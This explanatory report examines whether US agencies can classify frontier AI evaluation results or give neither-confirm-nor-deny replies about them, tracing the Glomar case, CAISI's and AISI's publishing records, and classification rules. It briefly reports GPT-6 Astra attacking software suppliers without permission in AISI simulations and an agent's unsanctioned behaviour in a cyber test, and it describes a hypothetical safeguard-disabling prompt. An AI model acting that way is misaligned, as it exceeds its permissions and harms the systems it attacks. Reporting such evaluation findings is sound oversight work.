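# Whether governments can withhold frontier AI evaluation results while neither confirming nor denying them

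## What do governments test, and what does it mean to neither confirm nor deny?

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Since 2023 the American and British governments have tested these models themselves, often before release, to find out whether they could, for instance, help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. These structured tests, usually called evaluations, examine what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

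Governments publish some of what they find and withhold the rest. If someone asks for the rest, officials may "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) that it exists. In the United States this is called a Glomar response, after a ship the CIA used in the 1970s. How much such a reply would hide depends on what an evaluation contains, and an evaluation has several parts.

### What an evaluation produces

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a good example of an evaluation result on 1 December 2026. It contains three separate pieces of information: the fact that AISI had tested three OpenAI models, the method, and the scores. Help Net Security, in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, in which the models had to recover an administrator's scrambled password with no planted route in and no instructions beyond the goal.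 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Evaluators also produce a list of weaknesses, usually in a model's safeguards. In this case, the weakness AISI disclosed was in its own test, where a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Finally, evaluators reach a judgement, and AISI's was that the newest models can compromise a hardened simulated network unaided. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre added that nobody should take this as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today.

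A government can release any of these parts without the others. In May 2026 CAISI, the American testing centre, announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, but it did not list the models or give any scores.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation of a Chinese model, is an example of more selective disclosure. It reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. For comparison, it gives a joint average of 28.5 steps for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", but the written findings do not name those models, so readers learn only roughly how any one of them did. Some of the benchmarks were also private.

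### Who runs the tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the US Commerce Department. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 but left its main role largely unchanged, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. In November 2026, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and reported that it had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader. Companies let it test their models under voluntary agreements. No one in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to act on its findings, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

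AISI is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like CAISI, it dates from 2023 and originally had "Safety" in its name, which the British government changed to "Security" in February 2025. AISI reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, which makes it much larger than CAISI, but it has no more power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) describe a consequence of this in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026, according to Politico, the White House asked American companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

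Unlike most outsiders, both bodies get models before release. CAISI's staff also frequently get versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a model's refusal to do a dangerous task doesn't show whether it could have done it. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can ask questions whose answers are secret. This seems to widen CAISI's work, since its task in 2025 was to lead "unclassified evaluations", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

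An outsider therefore cannot simply repeat a government's test. Somebody with enough skill could build a copy of Zero Energy and test the public GPT-6.2 Astra on it, but AISI tested a pre-release version, according to an OpenAI statement that the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber carried in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. AISI also ran its test without the safeguards that the public gets. If AISI had withheld that result, there might have been no other source for it.

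### How a request for records works

In the United States, the main legal tool for obtaining such a result is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request a record from a federal agency in writing. *NCND/Glomar* (2024), from the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), which mediates FOIA disputes, sets out the steps. The agency must disclose the record unless it reasonably foresees harm to an interest covered by one of FOIA's nine exemptions, which are numbered grounds for withholding. These interests range from national security to personal privacy. Officials ordinarily search for the record, redact or withhold what an exemption covers, and tell the requester which exemption they used. A requester who disagrees can appeal within the agency and then sue.

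Two exemptions matter most for the origin of NCND. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. The government classifies information by formally deciding that disclosing it would damage national security, and then restricts who may see it. Exemption 3 covers information kept secret under another statute, such as the law on intelligence sources and methods.

In a lawsuit over a withheld record, only the agency has read the record. Since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), courts have dealt with this imbalance by making the agency produce a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the ground for withholding it. The requester can then challenge each ground, and a judge who has to read the documents in private knows where to look.

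### Five ways to answer

Suppose a US agency tests an unreleased model, Model M, by giving it 50 attempts to break into a simulated hospital network, and it succeeds in 31. The testers also find a prompt that disables the model's safeguards, and they conclude that releasing the model unchanged would put real hospitals at risk. They record all of this in a 24-page report. The agency could handle the report in five ways, listed here from most open to most secret.

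| Response | What officials do | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Post the whole report | The test, the method, 31 successes in 50, the form of words and the warning |
| Publish with redactions | Post it with the form of words and most of the method blacked out | The test, the score and the warning, and that something is missing |
| Withhold an acknowledged record | Tell a requester that the report exists and refuse all of it under Exemption 1 | That the agency tested Model M and classified the result |
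| Decline to publish, when nobody has asked | File the report and say nothing | Nothing, unless someone notices a gap where a report used to appear |
| Refuse to say whether a record exists (NCND) | Tell a requester that they can neither confirm nor deny having any report on Model M | That the agency considers the existence of such a report exempt |

If an agency acknowledges a record but withholds it, the company's rivals still learn that Model M exists and was far enough along to test. The requester can also go to court and demand a Vaughn index, which might well reveal the report's date and length.

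The order of the last two is open to argument. An agency that stays silent tells the public even less than one that sends an NCND reply, because it cites no exemption and makes no decision that anybody could appeal. But it can stay silent only until a request arrives. Then it has to choose one of the other answers, and an NCND reply is designed for that situation. OGIS notes that an agency giving an NCND reply will ordinarily not search for the records. Litigating against the CIA in *Connell v. CIA*, the ACLU of D.C. objected that the reply completely defeats a request and spares the government from explaining why any document's contents are exempt. It called this a tempting opportunity for abuse.

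The distinction matters for AI because silence is easily confused with an NCND reply. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, though the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July. Blocking publication is a form of silence, and no NCND reply to a request about a particular AI evaluation is publicly known.

An NCND reply works only if officials give it whether or not they have anything to hide. If the agency answered "we have no such report" about every model it had never tested and kept NCND for the ones it had, requesters would soon read each NCND as a yes. The CIA gives much the same reason for adopting the phrase, saying that answering yes to some questions and no to others would have left "too many breadcrumbs".

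### The ship and the lawsuit

In March 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific, in about 16,500 feet of water. The Soviet military searched for months without finding the wreck. American intelligence found it, and the CIA wanted to raise it in secret. The billionaire Howard Hughes provided a cover story by announcing that his company would build a ship to mine manganese nodules from the ocean floor. The ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer ("Glomar" is short for Global Marine), began the salvage in June 1974. Its claw buckled on the way up, and part of the submarine broke off.

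Then burglars took papers about the project from a Hughes office. The D.C. Circuit's *Phillippi v. C.I.A* (1981) recounts how the CIA's director, William Colby, persuaded a long list of editors to hold the story. The columnist Jack Anderson broke it on 18 March 1975. President Gerald Ford met his advisers the next day, and Unredacted (2012), the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group, describes the declassified record of that meeting. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted to confirm the story as "a major American accomplishment", but Colby did not. He recalled that a summit with the Soviet Union had collapsed in 1960 after President Eisenhower took responsibility for the U-2 spy plane, and he did not want to force Moscow to respond again.

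Colby won. By then anyone in Moscow could read about the ship in the *New York Times*, so the operation was hardly a secret, but Ford's government still had not officially acknowledged it.

Harriet Ann Phillippi, a Washington correspondent for *Rolling Stone*, filed a FOIA request for records of the CIA's attempts to talk the press out of publishing, rather than for records about the submarine itself. The CIA replied that government involvement "can neither be confirmed nor denied", and claimed that Exemptions 1 and 3 covered even the existence of the records. According to Common Dreams (2014), a CIA lawyer working under the cover name Walt Logan had devised the answer to keep the secret without telling an outright lie.

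Unlike a false denial, an NCND reply does not mislead the requester. Had the CIA told Phillippi that it had no such records, she would have believed something untrue. The reply she received left her knowing no more than before, but she knew she had been refused and could challenge the refusal in court. The CIA had used Howard Hughes to spread the false manganese story, but answering a FOIA request was a different matter. Langbart (2024), in *“Neither Confirm Nor Deny” Before the Glomar Explorer*, traces the idea to June 1878, when Secretary of State William Evarts ordered his staff to give outsiders "neither affirmative or negative replies" about the department's business.

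Phillippi sued. The trial judge read two sealed government statements without her lawyer present and ruled for the CIA. She appealed, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* in 1976. Judge J. Skelly Wright treated the case as if Phillippi had asked for a single document reading either "Yes, we have records" or "No, we do not". A Vaughn index would have answered that question, so he did not require one at that stage. But he did require the CIA to file a public affidavit explaining its refusal in as much detail as possible, and to let Phillippi test it. The trial court could consider secret evidence only after that, and only if it still needed to. One judge dissented, arguing that the CIA's own statute already exempted it from disclosing its functions.

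The appeals court reversed the ruling for the CIA and sent the case back, contrary to the case's reputation and to Unredacted, which writes that the court upheld the CIA. The court did not decide whether this refusal was lawful. Phillippi had conceded that national security might sometimes justify refusing to confirm or deny, and the court ruled only on how the government must defend such a refusal. The test that courts now apply grew out of later cases.

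The CIA never had to defend its reply under the new procedure. In a Los Angeles tax case, the government had already disclosed part of its role in the project, and in May 1977 the Carter administration dropped the NCND position, under which the CIA had refused to say whether any records existed. The administration acknowledged that the CIA had run the project, had pressured the news media, and had 154 of the documents Phillippi wanted. It released 16 of them in full and 134 with deletions, and withheld the other 4.

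Phillippi kept seeking the deleted passages but lost in 1981, when the court upheld the deletions under Exemption 3. The government had still not officially confirmed the purpose of the voyage. Bennett (2024), a historian of the affair, notes that an appeals court weighing a FOIA case that year wondered whether the ship had been built for "some still-secret third function" rather than mining or salvage.

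## Which results have governments published, and which have they stopped publishing?

CAISI has published few of its evaluation results, and since the end of 2024 all its known reports on particular models have been about Chinese ones. In June 2026 administration officials reportedly told it to stop publishing model assessments, but two more appeared the following month. Britain's AISI tests many of the American models that CAISI tests and still publishes results that name them.

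### The reports that came out

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly published two reports on American models they had tested before release. Longterm Wiki's *NIST*, an index of the agency's publications, identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. NIST's list of the centre's announcements up to early June 2026 shows no later report devoted to an American model.

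| Date | Model | Developer | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic (US) | The US and UK institutes |
| Late 2024 | o1 | OpenAI (US) | The US and UK institutes |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek (China) | CAISI |
| Tested November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) | CAISI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | CAISI |
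| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | CAISI and AISI |

CAISI compares the models in these reports with American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* described that model as the most capable from any Chinese company at the time of its release. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier, but more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model, on five of seven benchmarks.

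Such comparisons are useful to American politicians, and in June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) credited CAISI with a leading role in making them public. CAISI also has less reason to withhold them. These Chinese companies release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so CAISI can download the models and run them on its own servers without the developers' help. CAISI needs a voluntary agreement to test an unreleased American model, and a company might stop cooperating if CAISI published something damaging.

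### The announcement that disappeared

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements also let the government keep testing models after their release. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security. In the same announcement, CAISI said it had "completed" more than 40 evaluations.

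CAISI claimed only to have completed more than 40 evaluations, but some later accounts said it had published them. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) makes this mistake and describes the evaluations as "a shared public baseline". About five reports on particular models were public by then, two of them from 2024. Even if some reports covered several models, CAISI must have kept most of its results unpublished well before anyone told it to stop.

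The announcement stayed online for less than a week. By the afternoon of Monday 11 May, its address returned "Sorry, we cannot find that page", according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link later redirected to CAISI's home page. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately answered questions about it.

In June, unnamed people told the *Wall Street Journal* that White House officials had instructed CAISI to take the announcement down while the officials completed an executive order on AI. Hindustan Times carried the report as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Nothing in it suggests that the figure of 40 was wrong or that anyone considered it secret. Copies of the page survive, though their legal effect is a separate question.

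### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Much of it is about defending government computer systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things.

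Section 3(a) calls for "a classified benchmarking process" to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies must also set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has passed it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. Officials are to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The section doesn't mention sharing them with the public, but doesn't forbid it.

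Section 3(a) covers only cyber capabilities. If CAISI tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, that test falls outside the benchmarking process that the order creates.

Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary review framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements.

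Those 30 days are a maximum, not a compulsory waiting period, and they run up to the release to trusted partners rather than to the general public. A developer that declines to take part breaks no rule in the order. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

Companies may still feel that they have little choice. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* says the government can pressure them through procurement, research funding and export controls. The government had already used stronger measures than the review framework. On 12 June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, it barred non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from non-citizens,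 so it suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 at the end of the month. It also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed.

The government first restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and then approved it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Transformer reports that CAISI's head had received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities and that his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline. CAISI therefore probably produced a result, but NIST's later lists of publications include no assessment of the model.

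### The June instruction and the July reports

The instruction for CAISI to stop publishing came separately from the executive order and is known only from press reports. The order doesn't mention CAISI, although the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, is among the officials whom the other agencies must consult.

According to Hindustan Times, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 9 June that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies. The sources were again unnamed. A White House spokeswoman responded by calling the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" and praising Cairncross, but her quoted statement didn't address the instruction.

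The motive for the halt is uncertain. Some of the paper's sources saw it as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation, and some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. On that account, the halt was more about who controls testing than about the danger of any particular result. The officials who gave the instruction might well explain it differently, since a security agency could reasonably want to decide what is sensitive before anyone publishes more.

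If CAISI received a complete ban, it didn't last. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that the centre finished work on that Chinese model on 8 July and that the findings came out on 17 July, more than five weeks after the reported halt. CAISI and AISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 also came out that month.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains substantive results. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, at the time of its release. It ranked the model's overall ability alongside GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, and its cyber ability alongside Anthropic's Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved developing an attack on a piece of software.

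CAISI produced the overall ranking by placing 35 models on one scale, using their results on 15 benchmarks. It assumed that a model's probability of solving a task is σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ converts the gap between them to a number from 0 to 1. On CAISI's charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead should solve it about 91% of the time.

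That method requires American results, and CAISI published them. On ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. CAISI ran the three American models with their outer safeguards switched off, a setting that the public versions don't offer. During a reported halt, the American government therefore published how well three named American models attack software without those safeguards. The Kimi K3 assessment revealed much less, because it gave an average for unnamed American models.

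CAISI treats American and foreign models differently. It gives Chinese models their own reports, in which American models appear for comparison. The June instruction can't have created that difference, because CAISI's own reports were already about Chinese models in 2025, when no halt was in force.

No official has explained how the July reports fit with the instruction. Officials may have made an exception for open-weight models, which the review framework also reportedly excludes, according to Campus Technology. Or they may have exempted Chinese models or cleared the two reports individually. Some kind of exception seems more likely than a general lifting of the halt, because no reports on American models followed. But an exception for Chinese or open-weight models should have allowed more reports like these two, so it doesn't explain why none appeared after July.

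### From August to November

The White House said it had finished the review framework by the August deadline but didn't publish it. The benchmark behind it is classified. According to Campus Technology, the administration hadn't said which models the framework was likely to cover or when testing would begin, and a group of Democratic senators asked for a public version. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reportedly read a draft and sent joint comments on it. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unreleased.

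The secrecy of the framework is different from CAISI's silence about its results. If the framework were public, outsiders would know how the government reviews a model even without seeing any scores. In September, someone choosing an AI model for a hospital or a bank could not learn the rules of the review or how any model had done in it.

A company did publish some work involving the centre. In October Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. It had developed the test with CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, and the government had chosen chemistry as the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Even when a model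 recognised that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered. The results came from Scale, so they don't show that the government had resumed publishing its own.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics feared that the centre's findings "could be altered or muted" to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI.

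The Associated Press's wording is slightly too broad if it means everything the centre produces. By 15 November, NIST was listing a new document from the centre on how to prepare for and respond to incidents while training and testing AI, though this is guidance and may have come out after the article. On 24 November, the centre's NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still had the GLM-5.2 assessment as its only news item. The page also still listed the centre's 2025 task of leading unclassified evaluations, so officially the centre still had results it could publish without declassifying anything.

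### Britain still publishes

AISI has kept reporting on American models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI placed GPT-5.5 among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, and found that it was the second to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. On 28 September AISI published an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra, during simulations, attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI has also published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its cyber tests. In October it described how it had since tightened the security of its evaluations and what it still had to do.

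Companies also publish some of AISI's findings. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none from CAISI. The documents don't show whether CAISI found fewer or reported them only in private.

AISI doesn't publish all its results. When it released a comparison of open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks in July 2026, it mentioned that "internal evaluations" from 2025 had put open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. AISI gave this figure to show that the gap had since narrowed, so readers got a summary of the internal result months after the tests.

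AISI's report of 1 December is among its most striking. It covers Zero Energy, a simulated company network that two OpenAI models broke into. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, presumably its fastest run, since the median was 15.4 hours. AISI also reported that the models "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research", which it had not seen a model do before.

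AISI wrote in the report that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared" and that readers should treat the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". This probably means that AISI thinks its test understates the models, though it could also be read as an admission that AISI was holding back stronger results. AISI called the findings a conservative estimate, and it based its belief on new behaviour it had observed rather than on further scores. It also disclosed that the test left out the models' usual safeguards and any human defenders who might have noticed the intrusion. AISI plans to run the same test on other companies' models.

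## When can an evaluation result be classified?

An agency can withhold a report without classifying it, so CAISI's silence since July 2026 doesn't show that its results are classified. To classify a result, an official has to meet the conditions in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in December 2009. The text is on an archived White House page, *21st Century Government*.

Obama's order still defined the classification rules in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which monitors classification across the government. No order appears to have replaced it by December. Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, calls for a classified benchmarking process but contains no classification criteria, so the criteria in Obama's order presumably apply. A president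 can classify information personally, and Trump's order may be enough to make the benchmarking process secret, but it leaves open whether every score is secret too.

Under section 1.1 of Obama's order, all four of these conditions must hold:

- An official with the power to classify makes the decision.
- The government owns or controls the information, or produced it, or had somebody produce it.
- The information falls into at least one of eight categories.
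- The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

### Who can classify, and what

The power to classify belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials the president designates, and anyone to whom they properly delegate it in writing. These officials must take training every year on how to avoid overclassification. Those who skip it lose the power until they complete the training, unless their agency grants a waiver.

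Many people who mark documents as classified don't decide whether the information should be classified. An official with the power to classify information writes a guide listing which facts about a subject are classified and for how long, and other staff apply it. If an NSA guide made all success rates on the agency's cyber benchmark Secret, an evaluator would mark a new model's score Secret without considering whether releasing it could cause harm. For a programme that tests many models, the guide probably matters more than any later decision. No such guide for AI evaluations is publicly known.

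An evaluator may find a result that seems to need classifying but have neither the authority to classify it nor a classification guide to follow. The evaluator must then protect the result and send it to an agency with the right expertise and authority, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. CAISI could well have to do this with a surprising biology result.

The government easily meets the ownership condition for its own tests because its staff produced the result, even though a company built the model. A test that a contractor runs for an agency also meets the condition.

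A developer's own test results are harder to classify, even if the developer gives CAISI a copy. Officials control that copy, but the order doesn't define "control", and the developer still has the results on its own servers.

### Which subjects, and how much damage

The order has three levels of classification. An official can mark information Confidential if disclosing it could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". An official who has significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and an official who has significant doubt about whether the information needs to be classified at all must leave it unclassified.

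"Damage" here means harm to the national defence or foreign relations of the United States, including its defence against transnational terrorism. The classifying official must be able to identify or describe that harm, but the marking on the document needs only a concise reason, which must at least cite the category. A reader of a classified evaluation might therefore learn that it concerns "scientific, technological, or economic matters" without learning what harm officials fear.

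American officials can more easily classify the results of some joint tests with Britain. The order's category of foreign government information includes results that American officials produce under a joint arrangement with another government, if the arrangement requires confidentiality. The order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of such information causes damage. If CAISI and AISI had agreed to keep their assessment of Kimi K3 confidential, an American official could have relied on that presumption instead of explaining how disclosing the scores could cause damage.

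### Four invented results

Model M, the invented model from earlier, broke into a simulated hospital network in 31 of 50 attempts, and its testers found a prompt that disables its safeguards. Suppose the agency also gives Model M a biology test and tests another model, Model N, which turns out to be harmless. The letters in the table refer to the categories in section 1.4 of the order.

| Invented result | Category it would need | Damage an official might describe |
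|---|---|---|
| Model M breaks into the hospital network in 31 of 50 attempts | (g), capabilities of systems, or (e), scientific and technological matters | A hostile state learns that the model is worth stealing |
| Model M correctly answers 80% of questions about growing dangerous viruses | (h), weapons of mass destruction | Terrorists learn that the model could stand in for an expert |
| A particular prompt disables Model M's safeguards | (g), vulnerabilities of systems | Anyone who reads the prompt can use the model for attacks |
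| Model N gives no useful help with any attack | (e) at most | Adversaries learn which dangers the government tests for |

The official could try to classify the hospital score under category (g), which covers "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations, infrastructures" and similar items if they relate to national security. A commercial AI model fits the wording because it is a system with capabilities. But the rest of the list suggests things that the country relies on for its protection, and a chatbot sold to the public doesn't fit well among them. Category (e) is broader and probably safer for the official to use.

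The damage is harder to show. The hospital network is simulated, so the score reveals no real hospital's weaknesses. Criminals with a copy of Model M could do terrible harm by holding a real hospital to ransom, but the official would still have to connect that harm to national defence or foreign relations. Once the model is on sale, a hostile state can find out how well it hacks by trying it. CAISI published comparable scores for three named American models in July, so it is hard to argue that such scores are dangerous in themselves.

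The argument is much stronger before Model M's release, when a foreign intelligence service may not know how capable it is. It's also stronger if the NSA built the simulated network around its own methods of attack, because category (c) covers intelligence methods. Campus Technology similarly says that publishing the government's cyber benchmark in detail could help malicious actors evaluate or improve their own systems. That is a good reason to classify the test, but the agency could still release the figure of 31 in 50.

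An official could classify the biology questions and Model M's answers, which might help a terrorist a good deal in growing a virus, and still publish the score. The score seems to fit category (h) well, since that category covers the development, production and use of weapons of mass destruction, but a figure of 80% wouldn't help anyone grow a virus.

To classify the score as well, the official would have to argue that it helps terrorists choose a model. That argument is plausible, but in October Scale AI published results from the chemistry test that it had developed with the government's testing centre. An official who classified a biology score a month later would need to explain why it was more dangerous than the chemistry results.

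The safeguard flaw is the easiest of the four to classify, because the prompt itself is the means of attack. The flaw must still relate to national security, and whether it does depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. A prompt that makes a weak chatbot tell rude jokes, for example, wouldn't qualify.

Secrecy might also slow the repair if the company's engineers lack the clearances to see the prompt. Once the company has fixed the flaw, disclosing the prompt would do little harm. The official has to set a date or event for declassification, based on how long the information will stay sensitive, and the repair would be a natural event to choose. An official who can't settle on an earlier date must normally choose ten years, and may choose up to 25. Ten years is a long time for a frontier model, given that CAISI ranked an open-weight Chinese model alongside an American one only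 about six months older.

Model N's result barely qualifies for classification. The concern that it shows adversaries what the government tests for is again a reason to classify the list of tests rather than the result. A better argument is that if the government published all its reassuring results and classified the alarming ones, people would read its silence about a model as a warning. Agencies give NCND replies for much the same reason. But the order forbids officials to hold back information that needs no protection, and Model N's result needs protection only because releasing it could expose results about other models.

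An agency must mark which portions of a report are classified and, whenever practicable, put a small classified portion in a separate addendum. So it could publish most of the 24-page report on Model M and put the prompt in an addendum. When five Democratic senators asked the administration about the review framework in August, they suggested the same format, an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary.

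### When harmless facts become secret together

Under section 1.7(e), officials can sometimes classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts. The compilation must reveal an additional association or relationship that the separate facts don't reveal, and that association or relationship must meet the ordinary conditions for classification.

Suppose an agency tests ten American models against simulated versions of a hospital, a bank and a power company, and records the 30 scores in separate unclassified files. No single score is alarming. But putting them in one table shows that all ten models break into the power company through the same kind of equipment, which real power companies use. An official could reasonably classify the table, because it points to a weakness in real infrastructure that can't be seen from any single file.

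Evaluation results can't be classified just because they reveal a pattern when combined. An official must also be able to describe the damage to national security that disclosure could cause. CAISI's published ranking of 35 models showed how they compared in a way that no single benchmark could, but it's hard to see what damage an official could have described.

The rule's protection is also limited because the 30 files stay unclassified. If a requester asks for one score, the rule alone doesn't justify classifying it. The agency may worry that the requester will then ask for the other 29, since anyone could rebuild the table once all 30 are public.

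### Forbidden reasons for secrecy

Section 1.7 also prohibits officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative mistakes, to spare a person or an organisation embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. They may classify basic scientific research only if it is clearly related to national security.

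Most of these rules are hard to enforce because they depend on the official's motive. Suppose officials persuade the company to delay Model M for a month, and the agency's report then shows that the delay achieved nothing. They may not classify the report to avoid embarrassment. But if it also contains a hacking score that they can plausibly call dangerous, they can cite the score, and nobody reading the marking could tell which reason motivated them.

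The rule on competition has a similar weakness, because it forbids only secrecy that is meant to restrain competition. Campus Technology warns that the classified review could favour the largest AI companies, which already have security teams and government contacts, while smaller developers may find it harder to tell when the framework applies to them. Even if that happened, officials would not have broken the rule unless they had kept the threshold secret for that purpose.

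The protection from classification for basic research probably covers few evaluation results. When CAISI announced its new agreements in May, its director, Chris Fall, called rigorous measurement essential to understanding "frontier AI and its national security implications". Evaluators who describe their work that way can't easily argue that it isn't clearly related to national security. A general method, such as the formula CAISI used to rank models, is more likely to qualify for the protection than a score is.

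Someone outside the government can't sue under the order itself, because it creates no rights that a court could enforce against the United States. A FOIA requester can still dispute whether a record is properly classified, but has to do so without having read it. In practice, people with authorised access are best placed to object to a needlessly classified AI score. The order encourages them to challenge classifications they think are wrong, requires agencies to protect them from retribution, and lets them appeal to an interagency panel.

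Officials who deliberately or negligently classify something in violation of the order can face the same penalties as those who leak, from a reprimand to dismissal, but only if someone discovers the violation. If the director of ISOO finds one, the director must report it to the head or a senior official of the agency, which then decides what to do about its own staff.

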